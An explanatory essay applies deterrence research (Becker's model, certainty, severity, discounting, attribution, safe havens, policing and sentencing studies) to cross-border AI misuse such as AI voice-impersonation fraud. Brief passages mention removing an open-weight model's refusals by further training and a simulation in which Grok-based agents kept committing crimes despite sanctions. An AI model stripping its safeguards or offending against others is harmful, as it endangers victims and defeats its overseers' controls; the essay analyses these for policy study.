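# What deterrence research predicts about enforcement against AI misuse across borders

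## What deterrence is and who might be deterred from misusing AI

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect a sanction for it. The idea comes from eighteenth-century writing on criminal law, and criminologists, economists and scholars of war have since built on it. AI misuse, a newer subject for deterrence research, is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person, group or state to cause unlawful harm, such as fraud, intrusion into computer systems or sexual abuse imagery. Offender and victim are often in different countries, so the practical question is whether a government can deter someone abroad who may never enter a place where it could impose the sanction.

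In a US case from November 2026, prosecutors charged three men, two from Israel and one from Spain, over the theft of about $129 million from companies. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the men allegedly used AI to imitate the voices and images of real executives and talked lower-level employees into sending large payments. A hospital in Missouri allegedly lost nearly $5 million and a British technology company $11.5 million. The callers often targeted accounting departments, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). Spanish police arrested two of the men in the summer, British authorities detained the third in September, and the United States is seeking the extradition of all three. Each faces up to 104 years in prison.

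If the charges are true, the threat of prison in the United States did not stop these men when the scheme began in 2024, though it may have stopped others. People who are deterred don't appear in indictments, which is one reason deterrence is so hard to measure.

### Certainty, severity and celerity

The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, breaks the threat of punishment into three parts. Certainty is the likelihood that an offence leads to a sanction, severity is the size of the sanction once a court imposes it, and celerity is how soon it follows the offence. In the impersonation case, the legal maximum for severity is 104 years. Celerity is poor because about two years passed between the start of the scheme and the first arrests, and a trial is still some way off. Certainty is the chance, in 2024, that the men would end up in an American court, and nobody can infer that from the charges.

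Nagin points out that certainty is a chain of probabilities, one for each stage from arrest to punishment, though most studies treat it as the likelihood of being caught. A border makes the chain longer. The victim has to report the crime, investigators have to identify the offender, and the country where the offender lives has to hand them over. If, hypothetically, victims report half of such frauds, investigators identify the offender in a fifth of the reported cases, and other governments hand over a tenth of those offenders, then one fraud in a hundred leads to a trial.

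Arrest also has consequences that no court imposes, such as the loss of a job or the contempt of friends, and Nagin thinks these may far exceed the formal penalty. They depend on the people an offender associates with. Reviewing earlier research in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) note that computer crime carries little stigma among many of the young people who commit it.

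The founders of deterrence theory, Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, gave different weight to the certainty and severity of punishment. Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a harsh one that leaves hope of escape. Bentham reasoned in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that the profit of a crime is usually surer and quicker than its punishment, so the punishment must be made larger to compensate. Modern evidence mostly favours Beccaria. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught a far more powerful deterrent than the punishment.

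Deterrence depends on what people believe about the risk of punishment. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) finds that the perceived risk often differs widely from the actual risk, and concludes that behaviour follows the perceived risk. A fraudster who has never heard of the relevant American law, and who knows nobody in the trade who has been arrested, may put the risk near zero whatever it actually is.

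### Incapacitation and denial

If a court convicts the three men, other people in the same trade may hear of the sentence and stop. Criminologists call this general deterrence, the effect of a threat on anyone who might offend. Specific deterrence is the effect of punishment on the later conduct of the person punished, such as whether the men return to fraud after their release. Incapacitation works without changing anyone's mind, because the men cannot make the calls while they are in prison.

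Incapacitation prevents less crime when offenders are easy to replace. Tyler gives the example of a jailed drug dealer whose place another dealer takes. Whether the same happens with AI misuse probably depends on how scarce the offender's skills are, and they seem to be getting less scarce. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a threat report in which the AI developer Anthropic found that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over everyone else.

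Denial prevents an act by making it fail or take more time and resources, without threatening punishment. A company that confirms every large transfer by calling the executive back on a known number practises denial, and so does a model provider that refuses to imitate a stranger's voice. Neither has to know who the fraudster is. The political scientist Nye (2016), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, says the same of defence against computer attacks generally, though Nye counts denial as a form of deterrence. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, also count it as deterrence, which they define to include making failure more likely and increasing the time and resources required, as well as threatening reprisals.

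Defining deterrence narrowly, as prevention by threat of a sanction, makes it easier to judge whether sanctions work. The broad usage also covers denial, which means making misuse harder, since an attacker who expects to fail may not try. But if fraud falls in a year when banks tighten their checks and prosecutors announce new charges, someone who calls both "deterrence" can't tell whether the charges had any effect. Some measures can be either denial or a sanction, depending on the user. Closing an account only denies access to a thief who opened it that morning under a false name, but it penalizes a business that depends on it.

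### Offenders who adapt

The threat of punishment can change how people offend without stopping them. According to Howell and colleagues, the sociologist Jack Gibbs distinguished two kinds of deterrence in 1975. In absolute deterrence, people refrain from offending altogether, while in restrictive deterrence they offend less often, less seriously or more cautiously. Bruce Jacobs later found two forms of restrictive deterrence among crack dealers. Some made fewer sales to reduce their risk of arrest, and others developed tactics for spotting undercover police.

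A fraudster who makes half as many calls does less harm, but one who makes the same number and hides better does just as much, and lowers the certainty of punishment for every later offence. Restrictive deterrence can still be worth having, and Bentham listed it among the aims of punishment. Where the law cannot prevent an offence, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* advises steering offenders towards a less harmful one, and towards doing no more harm than their purpose requires.

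Displacement occurs when offenders move to other targets, places, services or methods after enforcement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists changes of time, place, target, tactic and type of offence. An online fraudster might switch from targeting American hospitals to targeting Brazilian ones, or from one company's AI model to another's. The Center uses "displacement" only when offenders change their own behaviour, and "replacement" when new people take over from those police have arrested.

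Displacement reduces the gain from enforcement but does not necessarily cancel it. In the Center's example, an operation prevents 100 crimes in one area but 50 more occur nearby, for a net reduction of 50. Enforcement can also reduce crime beyond its target, which the Center calls diffusion of benefits. *The Evidence on Displacement*, also from the Center, describes displacement as the exception in studies of policing. However, those studies mostly concern physical places, where a burglar who moves across town loses the benefit of local knowledge. Someone who switches AI services may lose very little, so the finding may not carry over.

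### What an enforcing state can reach

The same law can be a serious threat to some offenders but not others, depending on the enforcing state's reach, meaning its ability to arrest them or seize their money or infrastructure.

Nearly every kind of penalty can reach a domestic user. Police can arrest someone who uses AI to make sexual abuse imagery, a court can seize that person's savings, and employers and neighbours will hear about the charges. Anonymity may protect such a user for a while, but once investigators have a name, little else prevents punishment.

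When a criminal is abroad, the enforcing state can sometimes freeze money as it passes through a bank or seize a server in a friendly country. It can take custody of the criminal only if that person lives in or travels to a country that cooperates. The men in the impersonation case were in Spain and Britain. *Russian Man Extradited Over Malware Campaign Targeting Freelancers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another success, a Russian's extradition to the United States over a malware campaign aimed at 80,000 users of freelance services. Such cases make the news because the offender was caught, so they don't show how many others stayed in a safe haven, a country that does not arrest or hand over people who attack foreigners.

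Long before computers, Beccaria argued that sanctuaries, places where the law has no force, invite people to crime more strongly than punishments deter them. He accepted that crime might fall if it were punished everywhere, but he declined to endorse extradition treaties until laws were milder and the innocent were safe from tyranny.

States and their agents are the hardest to reach in person. *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US* (Arghire, 2026) describes as rare Montenegro's handover of an Iranian whom the United States accuses of hacking universities and companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Suspected Russian hacker from 'Void Blizzard' group charged in US* reports that a Russian suspect has also appeared before an American court in a case about the espionage group Void Blizzard. More often, the enforcing state has to put pressure on the government behind the hackers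 through trade, diplomacy or access to finance.

The leverage this provides varies a good deal. The ASPI Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* suggests that economic ties can alter the calculations of a major state such as China. A government with little foreign trade, however, has less to lose. Deterrence also depends on the act. Nye thinks it may be easier to deter a major state from using force than to deter criminals and other non-state groups from lesser acts. Most AI misuse falls well short of force, so a state that is cautious about war may still feel free to spy or steal.

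Proxies make it harder to tell foreign criminals from states. A government can hire a gang, give it targets, or leave it alone as long as its victims are foreign. Nye warns that finding the machine behind an attack does not establish who ordered it. After intruders stole 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. AI may make such mistakes more likely, because an attacker's skill is now weaker evidence of who they are. According to Otto, Anthropic's report covers both a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who used AI to produce tools for exploiting software flaws.

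### Liability, attribution and naming-and-shaming

Liability makes someone legally answerable for harm, usually through damages or fines. It works on people and companies with assets a court can take. Many offenders are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay or their money is out of the court's reach, and a fraudster in a safe haven can ignore a judgment of any size. Lawmakers can instead put liability on a gatekeeper, a company that can refuse the offender a service they need, such as a model provider, a web host or a payment firm. The threat of liability then deters the company from carelessness, and the offender faces denial, meaning the service is harder to get.

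Attribution means establishing who carried out an act. Almost every sanction depends on it, so better attribution can make punishment more certain for offenders of every kind, provided that a sanction follows. Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree, with different audiences to satisfy. The victim's government needs enough confidence to avoid retaliating against the wrong party, and can draw on secret intelligence. The attacker can deny everything but never knows how convincing the denial was. The public may want proof that the government would rather not release. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many technical experts doubted the claim until a press leak suggested that American agencies had access to North Korean networks. The leak also exposed a sensitive source.

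Public attribution means announcing who was responsible. It becomes naming-and-shaming when the accuser condemns an identified actor to damage its reputation. This works only on actors with a reputation to lose among the audience, such as a listed company, a licensed professional, or perhaps a government that wants good relations with the accuser. Prosecutors can add a bare indictment, which is a set of criminal charges published against someone they are unlikely to arrest. Such charges may hurt a hacker who hopes to travel abroad but have very little effect on one who stays at home. Governments use these tools regularly, but Hurel and Mott caution that it is hard to show that they caused any particular change in attackers' behaviour.

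### Who can see the misuse

How an offender gets access to a model affects whether anyone notices the misuse, which is the first step towards a sanction. A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The company can keep records, look for suspicious patterns, refuse requests, close accounts and pass what it knows to the police. Anthropic found the operations described in its report this way. Detection may still not lead to a sanction, since the account may be in a false name and its owner in a safe haven. A provider's report also covers only the misuse it noticed on its own service, so it cannot show how much happened elsewhere.

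Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. When someone runs the model on a private machine, the developer sees no requests and has no account to close, and the user can often remove the model's built-in refusals by training it further. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may be able to see requests that the developer can't. But an offender who loses an account with a provider that monitors use can move to a private copy, and this displacement hides the activity.

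Investigators then have to start with the victim. An impersonation fraud leaves evidence of a phone call and a bank transfer, whichever model produced the voice, and the money has to arrive in an account that somebody controls. Other misuse leaves less evidence, and a person who makes abuse imagery on a home computer and shares it with no one may give the police nothing to follow.

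## What the theory predicts when the offender is abroad

Most economic research on deterrence builds on a model that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if

p·U(Y−f) + (1−p)·U(Y)

exceeds what the person could gain by using the same time and resources in some other way. Here p is the probability of conviction and f is the punishment, expressed as a sum of money. For a prison term, f covers lost earnings and the value the person puts on lost freedom. Y is the income from the offence, including psychological rewards. U, the utility function, measures how much the person values a given sum. The first term covers the case in which a court convicts the offender, and the second the case in which the offender gets away with it. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, compare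 the decision to buying a lottery ticket.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud would bring in $100,000, the punishment is as bad as losing $300,000, and the probability of conviction is 0.2. For someone who values every dollar equally, the fraud is worth 0.2 × (−$200,000) + 0.8 × $100,000 = $40,000. If honest work pays $30,000, this person chooses fraud. Raising the probability of conviction by half, to 0.3, cuts the value of the fraud to $10,000, so the person takes the honest job. Raising the punishment by half instead, to $450,000, has the same effect.

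Becker showed that if all offenders were like this, a government could save money by convicting very few of them and punishing those few extremely harshly, since raising p requires spending more on police and courts. This idea is appealing for crime that crosses borders because foreign investigations and extraditions are slow and expensive, while writing a longer maximum sentence into law costs almost nothing.

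### Why certainty may count for more than severity

Becker also showed that if certainty does deter offenders more than severity, this would imply that they like risk. Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, explain the result with an offence that carries a 50 percent chance of a $500 fine. Raising the chance by a fifth produces a 60 percent chance of losing $500, and raising the fine by a fifth produces a 50 percent chance of losing $600. The average loss is $300 either way, but the larger fine is riskier because the offender is more likely to lose nothing and loses more if fined. It would do more to deter people who dislike risk, while the higher chance would do more to deter people who like it.

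The general proof compares equal percentage increases. A 1 percent rise in p lowers the value of offending in proportion to p·[U(Y) − U(Y−f)]. A 1 percent rise in f lowers it in proportion to p·f·U′(Y−f), where U′(Y−f) is the value of one more dollar to an offender who has just paid the penalty. Dividing both by p·f shows that certainty has the greater effect only if

[U(Y) − U(Y−f)] / f > U′(Y−f).

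The left side is the average value of the dollars that the punishment takes away. It can exceed the value of a dollar at the bottom only if each extra dollar is worth more to offenders as they get richer. Economists call such people risk-seeking.

Most people avoid financial risk, so it would be odd if criminals did not. Mungan and Klick think the best evidence that criminals differ comes from an experiment in which Michael Block and Vernon Gerety gave students and prison inmates in Arizona the chance to rig bids for contracts. The students responded more to the size of the penalty, and the inmates more to its likelihood. But both groups avoided risk when they answered hypothetical questions, and probably few of the inmates had ever rigged bids before.

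Certainty can also matter more for reasons that have nothing to do with a taste for risk. One is discounting, the tendency to care less about distant years than about the next one. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, give the example of an offender who discounts at 25 percent a year, so that each year in prison counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. If the first year has a weight of 1, ten years weigh

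1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 4.46.

Raising the sentence from one year to ten therefore makes the threat about 4.5 times as strong, while raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.5 makes it ten times as strong. Even an endless sentence would be only 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 times as strong a threat as one year. To this offender, the 104 years that each man faces in the impersonation case are hardly worse than 20 years.

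The economist Gordon Tullock saw no reason why a criminal should care whether the threat is a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years. Mendes (2004), in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, also thinks that certainty and severity should have equal weight in policy, and suspects that studies favour certainty partly because of how researchers build their statistical models. Mendes may be right about the studies, but for someone who discounts at the rate in the example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years is less than half as threatening as a 1-in-100 chance of one year.

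Real offenders seem to discount at least this heavily. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) studied a 2006 pardon in which Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners early. Those who reoffended had to serve the pardoned time on top of any new sentence, so two people with the same original sentence could face different penalties for the same new crime, depending on when they had entered prison. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used the fall in reoffending as the penalty grew to estimate that each year counts 0.74 times as much as the one before. At that rate, doubling a five-year sentence makes it 22 percent worse, and doubling a ten-year sentence only 5 percent worse. The estimate was 0.99 for the most educated, although few people in the sample had much schooling. If skilled online offenders resemble that minority, long sentences may deter them better than the average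 suggests, provided they expect to serve them.

Another possible reason is the stigma of arrest. Nagin notes that criminologists call its deterrent effect "fear of arrest". Mungan and Klick compare a certain day in jail with a 50 percent chance of a week there. Someone with no taste for risk would still choose the gamble if the stigma of conviction were worse than five days in jail, because the gamble gives them an even chance of avoiding it. Longer sentences don't add to the stigma. Polinsky and Shavell give a similar example in which the first year of prison does the offender 200 units of harm and each later year does 10. Lengthening a ten-year sentence by a fifth then makes the threat 7 percent stronger, while raising the probability of punishment by a fifth makes it 20 percent stronger.

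Police who catch a thief may also recover the stolen money. A higher chance of capture then lowers the expected gain from the crime and raises the expected punishment. Mungan and Klick point out that this can make the certainty of punishment matter more than its severity, even to people who dislike risk.

Fear of arrest won't deter an offender abroad if arrest is unlikely, but the offender can still lose stolen money without being arrested if the enforcing state can freeze the account. Discounting limits how much a long sentence can deter, which is a serious problem when the offender is very unlikely to serve it.

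### The chain of certainty across a border

For an offender abroad, it helps to split the probability of conviction into four parts:

p = detection × attribution × reach × conviction.

The chance that an offender abroad is punished depends on the chances that someone reports the offence, that investigators then identify the offender, that the enforcing state takes custody of that person, and that a court convicts.

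The following figures are invented. They describe the same AI-assisted fraud, committed once at home and once from a safe haven.

- At home: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216
- In a safe haven: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.0048

The fraudster has roughly a one-in-five chance of conviction at home and about a one-in-200 chance in the safe haven. The whole difference comes from how likely the authorities are to reach the fraudster.

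A longer sentence cannot close this gap if the offender's annual discount factor is 0.8. A life sentence then weighs at most five times as much as one year, so in the safe haven it produces a threat of at most 0.0048 × 5 = 0.024. One year in prison at home produces a threat of 0.216, nine times as strong. Rare but very harsh punishment, which is a cheap way to deter Becker's risk-neutral offender, therefore fails here.

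The table below compares several changes to the threat of a five-year sentence. It gives each threat as the number of days in prison, starting immediately, that would be equally bad for this offender.

| Change | At home | In a safe haven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 days | 6 days |
| Sentence rises from five years to ten | 352 days | 8 days |
| Attribution rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 398 days | 9 days |
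| Reach rises from 0.02 to 0.2 | does not apply | 59 days |

Better attribution raises p by half in both places, but offenders weigh the size of the threat against what they stand to gain. The improvement adds 133 days of expected prison time at home, which might well deter someone from a fraud worth a year's wages, but only about three days in the safe haven. A given improvement in attribution raises p in proportion to detection × reach × conviction, which is 0.36 at home and 0.008 in the safe haven. If reach were zero, even perfect attribution would add nothing to the threat of prison.

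The four probabilities can also affect one another. Publicly naming a suspect may make an arrest less likely, because the suspect stops travelling. Prosecutors can avoid this by keeping the charges secret and waiting for the suspect to take a holiday abroad.

Some other sanctions require far fewer steps than a conviction. If the enforcing state can freeze the proceeds of 30 percent of the frauds it detects, the fraudster loses the money in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 percent of cases, about 31 times the conviction rate for fraudsters in the safe haven. Freezing the money doesn't require an arrest, and investigators may not need to know who the fraudster is.

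The same arithmetic applies to the travel risk that a bare indictment creates. If prosecutors publicly charged everyone they identified, an offender's chance of being charged would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. For an offender in the safe haven, the threat of prison is equivalent to only six days, so losing the freedom to travel would add as much deterrence if it were as bad as 20 days in prison (0.3 × 20 = 6). In this model, bare indictments could therefore deter people who want to travel, even if almost none of them ever stand trial.

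### When a government gives the orders

In a state operation, the person prosecutors charge is usually not the person who made the decision. Economists call a relationship in which one party acts for another a principal–agent relationship, and *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) has a section on it. Becker's reasoning then has to cover both the government's choice to give the order and the officer's choice to carry it out.

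The government goes ahead if

V > q₁·D + q₂·E + q₃·O.

V is the value of the operation to the government. D is the diplomatic damage, such as a broken agreement or expelled envoys, and E is the economic damage, such as restrictions on trade or finance. O is the operational loss, such as losing tools or secret access once the victim discovers them. Each q is the probability that the government will suffer the corresponding damage or loss. An officer's prison sentence doesn't appear in the formula. It matters to the government only if it deprives the service of someone hard to replace or makes recruitment more difficult.

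Diplomatic and economic penalties depend on whether the victim's government is willing to respond, because it doesn't need custody of anyone to impose them. If the chance of detection is 0.5, of attribution 0.6 and of a response 0.5, again with invented figures, the attacking government faces a penalty 15 percent of the time. Raising attribution to 0.9 increases this to 22.5 percent. Attribution can therefore be far more useful against a state than against a criminal in a safe haven, but only if a response follows. The attacker may doubt threats of trade restrictions, since these also hurt the country that imposes them.

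Disrupting an attacker's operations depends less on attribution. A security company can publish a description of the attacker's tools without knowing who built them, and once other companies block those tools, the attacker has to replace them.

A career officer in a state operation has little chance of ending up in a foreign prison, but may be almost certain to be punished at home for refusing an order. Foreign charges are therefore unlikely to change the officer's decision. A freelance hacker who can turn down government work may also want foreign clients or holidays, which an indictment could put at risk. If indictments deter anyone in a state operation, they should deter freelancers more than career officers.

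### Beliefs about risk, and the pursuit of status

Durlauf and Nagin argue that much of the criticism of Becker's model is about particular assumptions, which researchers can change while still treating crime as a choice. For example, they can let p stand for perceived risk. A rise in the true probability from 0.0048 to 0.0072 then has no effect on offenders until they hear about it.

Even then, offenders may not react. Mungan and Klick note that people can be almost indifferent between a risk of 0.000001 and one of 0.000002, although the second is twice as large. This would make small improvements in enforcement against safe havens even less useful than they appear in the table. But news of a single dramatic extradition might lead offenders to overestimate the danger, and the effect would then be larger than calculated.

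A change in belief may not be enough to change behaviour. Nagin reviews research by Randi Hjalmarsson on young American men, whose estimate of their risk of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of adult criminal responsibility. Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

Some offenders want admiration more than money. Becker's definition of income, Y, covers this because it includes psychological rewards. With the invented figures for the safe haven, an offender has a 30 percent chance of being identified but only about a 0.5 percent chance of being convicted. If naming and shaming brings the offender fame among other hackers, better attribution could make the offence more attractive. The same public accusation might still deter a colleague who wants a respectable job.

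### Users who act through AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. If someone tells an agent to commit fraud, that person gets the money and would serve any prison sentence. The agent has no earnings or freedom for a court to take away. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) prefer to call rule-breaking AI systems "deviant" because the word "crime" assumes an intent that the systems don't have. They examine incidents in which agents broke rules without human direction, and cite legal scholarship on when to hold people responsible for what an AI system does. In AI misuse, by contrast, a person intends the harm, so the threat of punishment can deter that person if it reaches them.

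Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tried sanctioning the agents themselves in a simulated town of ten, all running on the same Grok model. In one of their studies the agents received 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. One agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, received 54 of those sanctions and committed 86 percent of the crimes, so the result rests mostly on one set of instructions. The researchers had also designed the enforcement system they were testing. By their own rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points and lost it about 69 on average, even if every reported crime was proved. An agent that weighed gains against penalties might therefore have offended too. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and liability still apply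 to the organisations that run agents.

Using an AI agent makes each offence easier to commit, so a smaller gain is enough to make it worthwhile. Using an agent may also lower the chance of conviction, if the user can plausibly claim that it went beyond its instructions.

However, a user whose agents commit thousands of frauds gives investigators thousands of chances to notice one and trace it, so detection and attribution might be nearly certain over the whole campaign. With the invented figures, this would raise the chance of conviction at home to about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In a safe haven it would still be only 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, because reach depends on where the user lives, not on the number of frauds.

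## Studies of policing and sentencing

In the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers tested deterrence theory by checking whether states with more certain or more severe punishment had less crime. They measured certainty as prison admissions per reported crime and severity as median time served. According to Durlauf and Nagin, these studies consistently linked greater certainty to less crime but usually found no such link for severity. Most criminologists still believe something close to this, although the method could have produced the same result even if punishment deterred nobody.

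### Why raw correlations mislead

Suppose two cities of 100,000 people each have 1,000 burglaries a year and send 50 burglars to prison. Police record every burglary in the first city but only half in the second. The second city therefore has half the recorded burglary rate (500 per 100,000 people instead of 1,000) and appears to have twice the certainty of prison (10 percent instead of 5 percent). Doubling the certainty seems to have halved burglary, though the cities differ only in their record-keeping. The error arises because recorded crimes are the numerator of the crime rate and the denominator of the certainty of prison.

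Crime also affects punishment. A city may hire more police in response to a crime wave, which makes heavily policed cities look like the most dangerous ones. Or a crime wave may overwhelm the courts, so that fewer offenders go to prison and a low certainty of punishment appears to have caused the crime. Where more imprisonment does reduce crime, it may do so through incapacitation rather than deterrence.

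Researchers in the 1990s compared crime with the number of prisoners per head in each state over time. Their estimates of the elasticity of crime with respect to imprisonment ranged from zero to −0.4, meaning that 10 percent more prisoners went with at most 4 percent less crime. Durlauf and Nagin doubt that these figures reveal much about deterrence. A state that sends 1,000 people a year to prison for one year each ends up with as many prisoners as a state that sends 100 people a year for ten years each, so researchers can't tell from the size of the prison population whether any drop in crime came from the certainty of punishment or its severity.

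Better studies rely on a change in policing or sentencing that had nothing to do with the crime rate, or assign the change at random.

### Police numbers and patrols

In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose immediately and sharply, but the effect on crimes such as fraud was smaller. Nagin finds this kind of evidence the most convincing because changes in crime did not cause the change in policing. The difference between robbery and fraud matters for AI misuse because online fraudsters, like Danish fraudsters in 1944, have little reason to care whether police are patrolling the streets.

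Later researchers studied smaller changes in policing. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok examined crime around the National Mall in Washington between March 2002 and July 2003, when the government raised the terrorism alert level four times. Police presence reportedly rose by half during the alerts, and crime fell by a statistically significant amount. In Cincinnati, police made fewer arrests for minor offences after an officer killed an unarmed Black suspect and a riot followed. Lan Shi documented a substantial increase in crime there.

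In *The Effect of Police on Crime*, Chalfin and McCrary (2013) used data on medium to large American cities from 1960 to 2010. They weighted each crime by its cost and estimated an elasticity of about −0.5, so 10 percent more police would mean about 5 percent less harm from crime. They attributed the difficulty of measuring this effect more to inaccurate counts of police officers than to two-way causation. They also found that police reduce violent crime more than property crime, which again suggests caution about applying the figure to fraud.

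Where police patrol also affects crime. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly chose some of these hot spots for extra patrols, which gave them on average twice the police presence of the others. Total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent. Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing. Crime fell significantly in seven, with no sign that much of it had moved to the surrounding streets.

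Nagin thinks police deter people mainly as sentinels, whose presence where a crime might happen discourages people from committing it. There is much less evidence that they deter people by catching offenders afterwards. Researchers who studied faster responses to calls found that they didn't lead to more arrests, perhaps because most victims call well after the offender has left. Better investigations probably don't raise the risk of arrest much either.

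Police who pursue a foreign fraudster nearly always act after the crime. A model provider that visibly monitors its users is closer to a sentinel, whose presence discourages crime before it happens. But users who stay away because they expect the provider to block them are responding to denial, and studies of patrols can't separate that effect from fear of arrest.

One aid to investigation, DNA records, does seem to have a large effect. Washington Monthly's *Where Left and Right Both Go Wrong on Criminal Justice* (2026) describes research on them by the economist Jennifer Doleac and others. When Denmark began taking DNA from people charged with felonies, their later conviction rate fell by 42 percent. Their offending may have fallen even further, because a DNA record makes any new crime more likely to end in a conviction. Of all the evidence on policing, this comes closest to a test of better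 attribution, although the Danish police could usually arrest the people they identified.

### Longer sentences

When teenagers in most American states turn 18, they move from the juvenile courts to the adult courts, which impose much longer sentences. Little else that affects crime changes on that day, so a sudden drop in offending at 18 would be good evidence that harsher penalties deter. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, looked for such a drop in the records of 64,073 people in Florida who had been arrested at least once before age 17.

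The chance that an arrest led to a conviction and a term in adult prison or jail rose from about 3 percent to 17 percent. Lee and McCrary estimate that the expected time in custody rose by roughly 230 percent, from 63 days to 207. But the odds of arrest fell by only about 2 percent, which could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out a fall of 11 percent or more.

Lee and McCrary also calculated that, under Becker's model, the odds of arrest should have fallen by about 94 percent if teenagers cared about next year almost as much as this one. The model can fit the data only if young offenders discount the future very heavily.

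The design can miss deterrence that happens before 18. A 16-year-old who fears the adult courts might leave a gang early, and there would then be no change to measure at 18. Arora, an economist at Columbia University, disputes the wider view that tougher sanctions don't deter young offenders.

The Florida records also show how quickly incapacitation can bias a study. About 20 percent of teenagers arrested just before they turned 18 were arrested again within 30 days, compared with about 10 percent of those arrested just after, most likely because the adult system held the older group longer. Anyone using annual figures to compare crime at 17 and 18 could mistake this difference for deterrence.

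California's three-strikes law threatened a much harsher penalty: 25 years to life for any further felony by someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for two such felonies but whose second conviction was for a lesser offence. The two groups were alike in age, race and time spent in prison. Arrests were about 20 percent lower among those with two strikes, which is a real effect, but their expected sentence had at least quadrupled. Helland and Tabarrok's calculations suggest that the extra imprisonment cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

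In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records so that defendants would face much longer sentences. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared the city's gun homicides with those in cities where homicide had previously followed a similar trend. They also compared adult and juvenile homicide arrests within Richmond. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

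A study of Italy's 2006 collective pardon found a much stronger effect. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova compared released prisoners who would have to serve different amounts of pardoned time if they reoffended, controlling for the length of their original sentences. Seven months after release, each 10 percent increase in the expected sentence was associated with 7.4 percent less reoffending. After a year, the figure was about 4.5 percent.

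The grantmaker Coefficient Giving points out another possible explanation. If two prisoners had the same original sentence, the one with more pardoned time left had spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, and may have reoffended less because prison had done less damage. The threat was also unusually personal, since each prisoner could work out how many months a new conviction would add, which few people considering a first offence could do.

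| Study | What changed | Change in crime | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalfin and McCrary, US cities | 10% more police | About 5% less, weighted by cost | About −0.5 |
| Lee and McCrary, Florida | Expected custody up about 230% at age 18 | About 2% lower odds of arrest | At most −0.05 in size |
| Helland and Tabarrok, California | Expected sentence up at least 300% | About 20% fewer arrests | About −0.07 |
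| Drago and colleagues, Italy | 10% longer expected sentence | 7.4% less reoffending at 7 months, about 4.5% at 12 | −0.74, then about −0.45 |

The figure for police doesn't measure the effect of certainty alone, because extra officers also reduce crime by putting offenders in prison and directly preventing some crimes. The table therefore can't show exactly how much better certainty works than severity, but it does show that some very large increases in severity achieved little.

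Nagin argues that each extra year deters less than the one before, as it would if offenders discount the future heavily. If so, the Italian and Californian results don't really conflict, since many of the pardoned Italians faced an extra penalty of months or a few years, while the Californians faced decades.

All these estimates are somewhat suspect. In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, Roodman (2017) reviewed about three dozen of the most credible studies and was able to reanalyse eight. Seven had significant statistical problems, and he substantially reinterpreted four of them. He still concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter crime, and that time in prison tends to make people more likely to offend after release. The Open Philanthropy Project, which published the review, was funding criminal justice reform at the time.

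### Swift and certain sanctions

Researchers have studied celerity, the speed of punishment, much less, partly because it is hard to measure. Nagin adds that even the theory is unclear. Someone who owes a fine gains by delaying it, but someone facing a month in jail may prefer to get it over with.

Most evidence on celerity, the speed of punishment, comes from programmes that also made sanctions more certain. David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. They found that the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells".

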